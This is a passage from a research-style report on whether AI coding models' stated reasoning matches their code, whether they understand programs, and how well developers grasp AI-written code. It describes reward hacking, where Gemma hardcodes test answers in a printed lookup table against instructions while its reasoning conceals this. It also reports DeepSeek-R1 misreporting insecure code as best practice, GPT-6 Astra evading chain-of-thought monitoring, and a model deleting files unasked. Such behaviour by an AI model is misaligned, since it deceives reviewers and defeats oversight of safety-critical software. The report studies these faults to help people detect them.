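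The code improved too, but less than the reasoning would lead a reader to expect. The share of functions with a recognised check, such as a test for an empty value, rose from 23% to 39%. The figures differ a lot depending on whether the reasoning had mentioned a check:

| Instruction | Reasoning mentions a check? | Functions | Share with a check in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 966 | 33.5% |
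| Plain | No | 1,016 | 12.9% |
| Security | Yes | 1,372 | 49.9% |
| Security | No | 648 | 16.7% |

Code is more likely to include a check when the model's reasoning mentions one. Even so, of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, half had no recognised check in the code under the security instruction, and two thirds had none under the plain one. These mismatches made up about a third of all functions under either instruction.

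In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B wrote a function that was supposed to validate a website's HTML content. The model's reasoning described parsing the HTML and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries that could help. The function compiled, but it contained only comments and `return true`, so it would approve any page.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the example. A program counted both the mentions and the checks by matching text, and nobody verified this measure by hand. Its list of words that count as mentioning a check includes "ensure", which the researchers had dropped from another of their lists because human annotators found it too generic. "Ensure the total is returned" would therefore count as a mention, and the code would seem to lack a check that nobody had proposed. The measure could also miss real mismatches, because the program counted any check in a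 function as a match, even if it was unrelated to the one in the reasoning.

Some of the mismatch may be because the models were poor programmers. More than a quarter of their functions were stubs (empty or placeholder code), and only 1% to 22% of the sections compiled, depending on the model. Under the security instruction, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model included a check in 34% of the functions for which it had mentioned one, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 55%. But size can't fully explain the difference, because DeepCoder, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, reached 58%.

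### Hidden lookup tables

A more worrying mismatch appears when training rewards a model for passing tests. Jia and colleagues gave Gemma3-4B faulty programs along with some of the tests that the repaired versions had to pass, and rewarded it for passing them. The model could earn the reward by repairing the program or by writing a lookup table, which just lists the right answers to the tests. For the pump, such a table might look like this:

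```python
def rate_ml_per_h(dose, weight, conc):
    if (dose, weight, conc) == (5, 80, 1.6):
        return 15
    return 0
```

This passes a test with the figures for the 80 kg patient, and it stops the pump for almost everyone else.

During training, Gemma's pass rate on the visible tests rose to nearly 100%, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common over the same period, but under ordinary training the model's reasoning almost never revealed them. In one example, the request included a comment telling the model not to hardcode the test inputs. The model hardcoded them anyway, after reasoning about edge cases without ever referring to the test values. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought this was ordinary debugging.

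The reward depended only on the tests, so training could teach the model to draw on the tests in the request directly when writing answers into its code, whatever its reasoning contained. Jia and colleagues tried to reduce this direct dependence without changing the reward. One method, the "update mask", prevents the answer from drawing directly on the request while the training program calculates parameter adjustments, so the useful information has to pass through the reasoning. Another, "CoT Gradient", lets only the reasoning part of the text contribute directly to the adjustments.

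With either method, the lookup table appeared in the reasoning far more often. CoT Gradient gave the most consistent results, and a language model used as a judge rated nearly all of the shortcuts as disclosed in the reasoning. A related method that blocked only the learning signal along the direct route did not help. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same pattern.

None of these methods stopped the model from cheating. The reasoning wasn't exactly a confession either, since in some examples the model introduced the table as a "corrected version" of the program. But a person or a simple program that read the reasoning could now see the table there. (Anyone who read the finished code carefully could have seen it too. Visible reasoning helps most when there is too much code to read.)

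Another experiment suggests that ordinary reward training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the training offers nothing to exploit. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and inserted wrong hints afterwards. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed. With CoT Gradient, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 90% of such cases. The models trained with each method followed wrong hints about equally often.

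Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, produced a plainer mismatch in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Given a sorting program, the model correctly labelled the running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list. The researchers had trained it on code paired with the wrong explanations, so the result doesn't show how often models do this without such training. It does show that a model's activations can contain the right facts about a program while its explanation gets them wrong, so finding those facts with a probe doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct.

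### Words that should not affect the code

The evidence on larger models is less direct. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on the full DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike, a security software company, gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only the standing instruction that came before them. It added details that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as that the code was for a financial institution based in Taiwan.

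CrowdStrike found that 19% of the programs DeepSeek's model wrote were vulnerable when the instruction included no added context. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were vulnerable, a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that training on political rules may have given these words negative associations that carried over into programming.

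CrowdStrike's figure for Tibet, 68 vulnerable programs out of 250, is probably too high. The company tested 121 combinations of phrases, with five answers to each task, and the most extreme of 121 results will usually overstate the real effect. Lawfare also suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results, and noted the lack of figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet. Another weakness is that a language model graded the programs, though it was 91% accurate on 85 that a person had also scored.

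The choice of model mattered more than the trigger words. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, without trigger words, the rates for the other models were 16% for a Western model with 120 billion parameters, 43% for a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and 51% for a Western model with 70 billion parameters. Even with the Tibet phrase, the full DeepSeek-R1 did better than the last two.

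CrowdStrike didn't measure how often the model's reasoning acknowledged the trigger words, so the study can't show how faithful that reasoning was. Two of its observations are still relevant. In one task, the model's code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet contained hard-coded secrets and wasn't valid PHP, yet the model stated that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". When the instruction mentioned Falun Gong, the model refused to write code 45% of the time. In some of those cases, it noted in its reasoning that the group was sensitive, decided to focus on the technical side and set out a detailed plan, but then gave only a one-line refusal.

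This kind of cause is troubling in safety-critical software because no engineer would think to trace a weak password check back to a customer's location, which should have no bearing on the code's security. Discovering the connection would require running the same task many times with and without the phrase about location.

### What larger models leave out

The missing checks, the hidden lookup tables and the GPT-2 explanations all come from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. None of these experiments shows how often the reasoning of a current commercial model misrepresents its code.

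In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) studied six larger "thinking" models, trained to reason at length before answering. The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Twenty-one people rated the reasoning behind 600 answers to Python tasks. The main fault was incompleteness, which affected 44.5% of the answers, while faulty logic affected only 7.5%. Missing edge cases made up about a third of all problems, and the most common type was a failure to check that input values were valid. In one task, the reasoning planned to convert exam scores to numbers without considering that a score might not be a number.

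Complete reasoning didn't guarantee working code. The raters found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's reasoning addressed 99.4% of the stated requirements on average, but only 40 of its 100 programs passed their tests. Even on hard tasks, incomplete reasoning correlated only weakly with failure (about 0.2). So a reviewer can't learn much about whether the code works by checking that the model's reasoning covers the requirements.

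These ratings concern the quality of the reasoning, and the raters had no way to tell whether it reflected the models' internal workings. The researchers had also told every model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps, because the raw text was often too long and tangled for people to judge. The raters therefore saw tidier text than the models would normally produce.

These models are old by now, and newer ones are not clearly easier to follow. OpenAI monitors the full activity of GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company, including their chains of thought. But according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that challenged it to do so.

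An account can also mislead a reviewer by leaving something out, even if everything in it is true. If a coding agent can't open the pump's manual and guesses the limit without saying so, the engineer has no reason to doubt the number. Such an omission is easier to catch than most kinds of unfaithful reasoning, because the software that runs the agent can log every file it tries to open, and anyone can compare that log with the agent's account.

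### The case for reading it anyway

Stated reasoning still has some value. In Shen and colleagues' data, the experts considered the reasoning faithful for about three quarters of the correct answers. In the small models that Mahmud and colleagues studied, a function was about three times as likely to contain a check if the reasoning had mentioned one.

Reasoning can also expose a bad decision before anyone reads the code. Xue and colleagues describe a task in which a model had to copy certain files into an archive, and its reasoning included a step to delete the originals, which nobody had asked for. In another of their tasks, the reasoning introduced a special case for one input so that the result would match the example in the request. A reviewer who read the reasoning in either case would have known which line of code to check.

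There is also good evidence that models use reasoning that comes before the code. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. Giving them a structured plan first raised the share of programs that passed all tests by 5–12% on average. With the same template, plans from GPT-5-mini led to a pass rate 7.5% higher than plans from a model with 7 billion parameters, and poor plans sometimes gave worse results than no plan. These differences show that the content of the plan influenced the code.

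This supports necessity but provides little evidence of completeness. The structured plans came from a separate model, and a good plan may already contain most of the solution. The experiment therefore shows that models follow a plan they receive, not that they write down everything that influences them. Jin and colleagues also found that smaller models often failed to carry out a plan properly where larger ones succeeded. This is a reason to expect large models to omit fewer checks than the models Mahmud and colleagues tested, though someone would have to measure it. There is less reason to trust an explanation that a model writes after the code, because it can't have influenced the code.

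Developers can address mismatches between a model's reasoning and its code by changing the training, as Jia and colleagues did, although nobody has yet shown that this works on the largest models. They can also compare each claim in the reasoning with the code. Mahmud and colleagues suggest doing this automatically, so that if the reasoning mentions a check, the function must contain one before anybody accepts it. Their text-matching program would be too crude for medical software, but a reviewer or a better tool could apply the same rule.

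Even unfaithful reasoning can be useful if it makes a claim that someone can check. Suppose the model writes that 999 ml/h is the pump's maximum rate. If the manual gives the same limit, the engineer can record it as a requirement, regardless of why the model chose it. If it doesn't, the engineer has found a fault that might have gone unnoticed without the explanation. Either way, the engineer still doesn't know where the model got the number. If it came from the example tests, those tests may have shaped other lines as well, and the model may have given equally plausible reasons for them, so the engineer has to check those lines too.

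## Whether models that write correct code understand it

A model might understand the pump routine well enough to change it safely even if its explanation of the routine is unreliable. Whether it does depends partly on what "understand" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

The least demanding view is that a model understands a program if it can predict what the program will do with a given input. CruxEval, a widely used set of short Python functions, tests this. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) sets a higher standard, under which a model that understands a program should predict its output for every input and stay right when someone writes the same program differently. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tests whether the model internally represents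 the program's state, meaning the values the program holds at each step. Safety engineers also need somebody who can justify the code. The students in Storey's example could probably have said what their product did, but they couldn't say why they had designed it that way.

### A small model that keeps track of a robot

Jin and Rinard tested the claim that a model trained only to predict the next token learns nothing about what programs mean. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. They kept five commands (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick one up) and left out loops and conditions. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, from scratch, on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Before each program, the training text included five pairs of grids. Each pair showed the grid before and after the program ran, but not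 the steps in between.

By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Halfway through, about 10% of its programs were correct. Over the next quarter of training, its programs became more varied and more like the training examples, but accuracy rose only to 25%. Accuracy passed 90% in the last quarter, so the model learned what programs look like well before it learned to write correct ones.

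The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to predict, after each command the model wrote, which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its start and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. At the end of training, the best probe averaged 82.3% accuracy and a simple linear probe averaged 63.2%. In the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

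Jin and Rinard tested whether the probe, rather than the model, was working out the robot's position. The activations might merely list the commands so far, and the probe might learn to calculate the position from that list. They trained new probes to predict where the robot would be if the commands had other meanings (if "turn left" turned it right, for example). If the activations only listed the commands, probes should be equally accurate for either set of meanings. The probes for the altered meanings were less accurate, which suggests that the activations reflect the commands' real meanings.

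This experiment is good evidence that next-token training can produce a record of program state. There is less evidence that the model also represents future states. The best probe predicted the robot's situation after the next command with 79.2% accuracy, lower than the 83.9% achieved by taking the robot's true current situation and assuming it won't change. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the record to choose commands. The robot's programs also had no loops or branches, so they were much simpler than pump software.

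### The case that models only predict

Zhao took the opposite view in February 2026, writing that code models do not fully "understand" their programming languages. The argument draws on mathematical results about learning a language from valid examples alone. For most families of languages, such a learner can never identify which language it is seeing, because no valid example can contradict a guess that is too broad. It can still learn to keep producing new valid programs by staying within a safe part of the language. A model can therefore write fluent Python without being able to tell whether an unusual Python program is valid.

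Zhao also separates predicting what usually follows from proving what must follow, and concludes that predictive systems "cannot prove mathematical theorems or guarantee program correctness". The claim about theorems is out of date, because models proved many open theorems in 2026, some in a form that software can check. Zhao's own ranking of tasks had predicted progress on proofs, since a machine can check a formal proof immediately.

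A checked proof is certain because the checker would reject a bad one, whatever the model understood. A model's prediction about a program, without a proof, has no such check. Zhao expects these predictions to be reliable for the kinds of programs people usually write and to fail for rare ones. This is compatible with Jin and Rinard's result, because a model could track the state of ordinary programs quite well and still lose track of unusual ones.

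### How the tests work

Most tests of larger models use short programs whose behaviour a computer can check. This invented function is typical:

```python
def total_dose(doses, limit):
    total = 0
    for d in doses:
        if d > limit:
            break
        total = total + d
    return total
```

Take doses of 3, 5, 12 and 4 and a limit of 10. The function adds 3 and 5, stops when it meets the 12, and returns 8. Researchers can ask several questions about it:

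| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What does it return for these doses? | 8 |
| Change the input | What if the third dose is 9? | 21 |
| Predict an error | What if the second dose is the text "5"? | It stops with a TypeError |
| Reach another path | Which change to the input would keep `break` from running? | Lowering the 12 to 10, for example |
| Judge equivalence | Would it do the same with `continue` instead of `break`? | No, it would return 12 |
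| Follow altered rules | What does it return if `>` means "less than"? | 0 |

The function's name suggests that it adds up all the doses, so a model that relied on the name would answer 24. Renaming the function and its variables doesn't change the correct answers, so any drop in accuracy shows how much the model depended on the names.

### New inputs and new names

In April 2026, Spiess and colleagues tried most of these changes on 14 models. They took CruxEval functions and made ten new inputs for each. Separately, they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or replaced the names with common but irrelevant ones from other Python projects. The 11 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, got between 12% and 67% of the original outputs right and mostly lost only a few points on new inputs. The three commercial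 models did much better on the original questions, but one of them lost a good deal:

| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2 was right on every input for only 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. Spiess and colleagues take the 56% as a sign of weak understanding. But if GPT-5.2's mistakes had been spread randomly across the functions, it would have been right on every input for only about 10% of them, so it seems to have followed some functions thoroughly and others hardly at all.

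Another result casts doubt on GPT-5.2's original score of 99%. When the researchers added instructions to the prompt about data types and errors, its accuracy on the original inputs fell to 76%, about the same as after any other change. Memorised answers to a public benchmark would produce this pattern, though the researchers didn't test for them. They also used each company's default settings, so the models may have reasoned for different lengths of time before answering. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2's near-perfect benchmark score was a poor guide to how it would do on slightly different questions. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that not all models have this weakness.

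The models had more trouble with programs that crash. With the standard prompt, which doesn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. When the prompt mentioned errors and gave an example, they reached 81% and 98%. The models could usually work out that the code would fail, but they often gave an ordinary output when the prompt didn't mention errors.

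*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026), also from April, combined two tasks for each program. A model had to list the lines that would run for one input, then change the input so that the program reached a branch it had missed. Of 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4 did best. On its first attempt it got both parts right for 87.6% of the simplest programs, but for only 55.3% of the 47 most complex ones. On those 47, it found a suitable input 91.5% of the time but listed the lines correctly only 59.6% of the time. Finding an input requires understanding one condition, while a single mistake makes the whole list of lines wrong, so some of these failures may come from losing track of the steps rather than misunderstanding the code. Others were plainly misunderstandings, as when the model confused `splitlines()`, which cuts a text at line breaks, with `split()`, which by default also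 cuts it at spaces.

### Rules that differ from the usual ones

A harder test changes the language itself. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (September 2026), Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave open-weight models the complete rules of a small C-like language. The models had to predict whether each program would run to the end or stop with an error, and name the rule behind any error. The researchers started with 491 valid programs and made five copies of each with faults such as division by zero or an undeclared variable.

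They then changed the rules in two ways. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In the other they replaced the usual symbols and keywords with new ones, such as a star for addition. The prompt set out the new rules each time. These are the results of the three best models on short programs written by people, with the rules in the more detailed of two formats:

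| Model | Usual rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 97% | 78% | 68% |

All three models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On machine-generated programs, half of them longer than 786 lines, they scored 76–90% with the usual rules, 44–57% with swapped symbols and 29–57% with new symbols. Random guessing would score 18%.

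Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training and don't apply the rules systematically. The table supports a slightly milder reading for DeepSeek-Qwen and Ministral, which followed new rules fairly well when the symbols were also new but had more trouble when a familiar symbol had an unfamiliar meaning. Across the models in the study, however, the median loss on the short programs was larger with new symbols (32 points) than with swapped ones (19 points). The weaker models may need familiar symbols to follow a program at all.

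Some of the errors were trivial. In one case DeepSeek-Qwen correctly reported a division with a remainder by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, and the scoring counted this as wrong. More often, a model declared a faulty program sound. That was the mistake in 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen's 822 failures on programs that another model had translated from C++. (Five in six programs were faulty, which left plenty of room for this kind of mistake.)

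Writing code in an unfamiliar language is harder still. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, September 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 92 tasks from five programming games, each with its own tiny instruction set. One game has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less, so even addition takes several steps. The prompt explained each instruction set but gave no solved tasks. The best model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 tasks at the first attempt and 56 after up to four more, each with feedback from running the previous program. Across all models, 89% of first attempts at the one-instruction game weren't valid programs. The models often described a sensible plan and then wrote a program that didn't carry it out, much like the missing checks that Mahmud and colleagues found. A limit of 4,096 tokens per reply may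 have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

None of the models in these two studies has more than 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024. Larger and newer models may do much better, especially with feedback.

### Agents that can run the code

In most of these tests, a model has to answer without running the code, whereas a coding agent could run `total_dose` and read off the 8. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, October 2026) compared the two situations using CABRA, a Microsoft Research framework. CABRA generates artificial programs, so researchers can make a task larger in one respect and keep everything else the same, which isn't possible with tasks from real projects.

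Each program is a network of small functions that call one another. A model has to make one of five changes:

- delete functions that the program never uses
- pass a new parameter down a chain of calls
- pass a new result back up a chain
- move a slow call so that it runs only once
- move a repeated calculation into a shared function

The researchers made the tasks larger by adding functions to edit, functions to ignore, steps needed to work out whether a block of code would run, or instructions to obey at once. The number of each ranged from 5 to 200. With three types of data and 20 tasks for each combination, this came to 6,840 tasks. A solution counted as correct only if every function gave the right output on 50 random inputs and the program met the task's other rules.

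Eight models worked without tools: GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Grok-4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS 120B and Mistral Large 3. Each of the six agents ran in GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding tool, and used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The models without tools became less accurate as the tasks grew. The agents stayed nearly perfect on everything except the longest lists of instructions, where all but Opus 4.7 slipped. The tools explain most of this difference. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were in both groups, and except on the long lists of instructions, they got worse with size only when they had no tools. On large tasks of the other three kinds, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools even beat GPT-5.5 without them. The agents searched for names, wrote scripts to edit the code, and ran parts of the program to see what happened.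 A script that renames one function can rename 200, so the size of the task hardly mattered.

Balepur and colleagues sorted the agents' tool calls into types. As tasks grew, the agents generally spent more effort reading and analysing code, but they spent more effort editing only when the number of instructions increased. This led the researchers to suspect that understanding code was harder for agents than changing it.

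Balepur and colleagues looked for the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, using published runs of six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Success had a correlation of −0.200 with the number of reading and analysis calls and −0.159 with the number of lines edited. Both correlations are very small, accounting for about 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success. Cause and effect are also unclear, because an agent that is stuck will go on reading. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between the models, the total amount of text an agent produced while using tools predicted failure better than either measure. This looks more like agents working longer on tasks they fail than like a specific problem with understanding. The researchers acknowledge that all the correlations are low, and give this as a reason to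 prefer controlled tasks.

CABRA is designed to require a lot of comparison and little editing. The agent gets classes (bundles of related code) that do almost the same thing, and it has to move everything they share into a common parent class and leave only the differences behind. For example, two classes might control two models of infusion pump, with one capping the rate at 999 and the other at 200. CABRA's classes contain meaningless arithmetic instead, and their similarities are disguised by different variable names and line order, and `3 * a` may appear as `a + a + a`.

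Here the agents' accuracy did fall as the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines. Opus 4.7 still handled 50 lines without difficulty but had trouble at 200. Most of the models without tools never got half the tasks right at any size. Of all the disguises, renaming the variables did the most harm, since every agent improved most when the researchers left it out. (Some agents in the main runs had used folders that they shared with other agents, but the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated part of the experiment with each agent isolated.)

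The failures are less alarming than the scores suggest. To pass, an agent had to preserve the behaviour of both classes and keep the separate parts as short as possible. The merged code still behaved correctly in more than 90% of cases, and most failures left too many lines separate. Accuracy was much higher when the prompt said that only one line differed. An untidy merge wouldn't hurt a patient, but a change in behaviour could, so for pump software the share of merges that changed behaviour, up to a tenth, matters more than the overall score.

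### Whether running the code counts as understanding

One could reply that an agent with tools understands code in any sense an engineer should care about. Jin and Rinard point out that expert programmers also use debuggers to step through programs, and nobody considers them less expert for it. Balepur and colleagues count an agent's reading and analysis calls as acts of understanding. Running a program is also more reliable than predicting its output, because the computer applies the language's actual rules. An agent that ran Marinov's programs through an interpreter for the altered language would not need to remember that `+` means subtraction.

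This seems right for predicting behaviour. It would be odd to mark an agent down for running code when a careful person would do the same, and tests without tools probably underrate the agents people use at work.

But running code shows only what someone thinks to test. An agent that runs `total_dose` on lists of small doses will never see the `break` take effect. The merging task shows the same limit. The agents had every tool available and could have compared the two classes on thousands of inputs, but they still had to work out which lines corresponded, and no standard tool did that for them. Some code, such as a routine that depends on the timing of a motor, is also hard to run safely or realistically.

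Running the code doesn't help an agent justify it. However many times an agent runs the pump routine, it won't learn whether the pump needs the limit of 999. If it finds the reason in a document, it can cite it as well as a person could, but neither tools nor a perfect model of program state will supply a reason that nobody wrote down.

### Which failures would matter in an old codebase

Safety-critical software can stay in use for decades and be maintained by different people. Some of the failures in these tests would do little harm in such software. For example, a model that loses count in a long loop can run the loop instead.

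Misleading names are more dangerous. In old code, a variable called `rate_per_hour` may hold a rate per minute because somebody changed the calculation but not the name. GPT-5.2 lost more than 20 points when the names were no longer helpful, and renaming also lowered the CABRA agents' performance. People have the same weakness. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) cites research in which misleading cues gave programmers a false first impression of code.

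Local rules that contradict common practice would cause similar trouble. A company might have its own language for programming a device, or a rule that a reading of zero means "sensor disconnected". Marinov's results suggest that a model, at least an older open-weight one, may be given the rule and still revert to the usual meaning. The mistake could look normal to a reviewer from outside the company.

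Failure paths need particular care because safety-critical software has to behave well when a sensor breaks or a value is missing. The models in the study by Spiess and colleagues often overlooked errors until the prompt mentioned them. Engineers can fix this fairly easily by always asking about errors, but they have to know to ask. Near-identical product versions are also a risk, because an agent that overlooks one different line could set a limit of 999 ml/h for a pump with a maximum of 200 ml/h.

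Large codebases add a problem that tests on single functions can't show. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) notes that a prompt rarely contains a complete program, so a model's conclusions depend on assumptions about code it hasn't seen. If the pump routine calls a function in another file, a model may assume that the function returns a weight in kilograms when it actually returns pounds. An agent can open the file to check, provided it doesn't take the unit for granted.

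A model's mistakes about code are hard to predict from the code's length or complexity. In *Beyond Accuracy* (January 2026), Mächtle, Serr and colleagues gave models a program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. GPT-OSS 120B was correct 96% of the time, and three other open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters about 74% of the time. Some 300 measures of the code, including its length and number of branches, predicted a model's success with an average AUROC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. A separate neural network, trained on each model's record of right and wrong answers, reached 0.86 but gave no reasons for its predictions. Reviewers who focus on long or complicated code would therefore miss many mistakes, because models also go wrong on code that looks simple.

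## What developers know about the AI-written code they ship

Somebody usually has to approve AI-written code before it goes into use. An engineer who writes the pump routine by hand has to work through every line, but one who gets it from a model may study it, skim it or only run the tests. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much people know about the code in each case, mostly with small groups and tasks that take an hour or two.

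### Learning with a model's help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to write two short Python programs with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers did the study in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and so had no commercial reason to want a result that made them look bad. The programs used Trio, a library for running several jobs at once, which none of the developers had used. One program had to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones. The assistant could write complete, correct code for both. Afterwards, all the developers took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

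According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), people who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, while those without one averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

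Four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%. Two others also let it write the code but then asked it questions about the code, and they averaged 86%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the questions may not have caused the higher scores, because participants chose their own way of working and people who ask questions may be better learners anyway. The same paper cites a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, so AI help doesn't always reduce learning.

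The quiz was about Trio in general. A developer could do badly on it and still know their own program well.

### Knowing one's own program

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this more directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each person wrote one program alone and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults in the finished programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked each person to find them by reading the code. For the third task, people searched a ready-made program they had never seen.

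| Program | Time writing it | Time searching it | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with a chatbot | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80.0% |
| Never seen before | – | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

The disadvantage of using the chatbot looks modest. Each program had four faults, and chatbot users missed about one extra fault for every three people. The evidence that they searched more slowly is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The test also gave an advantage to people who wrote the code themselves, since anyone who remembers the original can spot a later change without working out what the code does. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code this way, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. In real work, the author's faults are usually there from the start, so remembering the original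 doesn't help to find them.

The bottom row is more worrying for safety-critical software, because a reviewer, or an engineer whose agent wrote everything, is in much the same position. People missed a third of the faults, and 17 of the 134 places they marked as faulty were fine. (They couldn't run the program or look anything up, so a reviewer at work might do better. This program also had five faults instead of four.)

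Participants knew less about the chatbot's code but did not compensate by checking it more. Ten said they had checked it only superficially, and one recalled the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants tested their two programs.

A coding agent leaves its user with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at the full code. The questions covered which of two equivalent snippets the code contained, what a snippet was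 for, and what would happen if someone changed it.

The students with the agent built better games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They could review each edit, and the agent summarised its work for them. Seven students who approved edits one file at a time averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot group's average, and six who let edits through automatically averaged 62%.

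Among the students who used the agent, those with weaker programming knowledge built games as accurate as those of stronger students but understood their own games less well. No one could have told from the finished games alone which students understood their code. Before agents, working code was reasonable evidence that its author knew how it worked, and many companies probably still treat it that way.

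In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between results and understanding when 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With GitHub Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but did no better on questions about the application. They had all worked without Copilot first, so one might have expected them to know the application better by the Copilot session. Still, 15 students are too few to rule out a moderate change in understanding in either direction. After writing code, the students who understood the application best went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the others.

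### Spotting what is wrong

A reviewer also has to recognise when something is wrong. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Some researchers hope that people can review a few assertions instead of all the code. For the pump, a model might write:

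```python
assert result == dose * weight * 60 / (conc * 1000)
```

This assertion looks right because it repeats the formula, but it would stop the program whenever the cap applied. The programmers in the study had to say whether such assertions correctly described a function they could assume was sound.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. A wrong assertion for it would have rejected correct output whenever the first list contained a shared item twice, and only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed the error.

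At these rates, a programmer's approval adds little information. If half of a model's assertions are correct, an approved one has a 59% chance of being correct. If 90% are correct, approval raises the chance to only 93%. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but those could be just as hard to spot. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experienced programmers did better.

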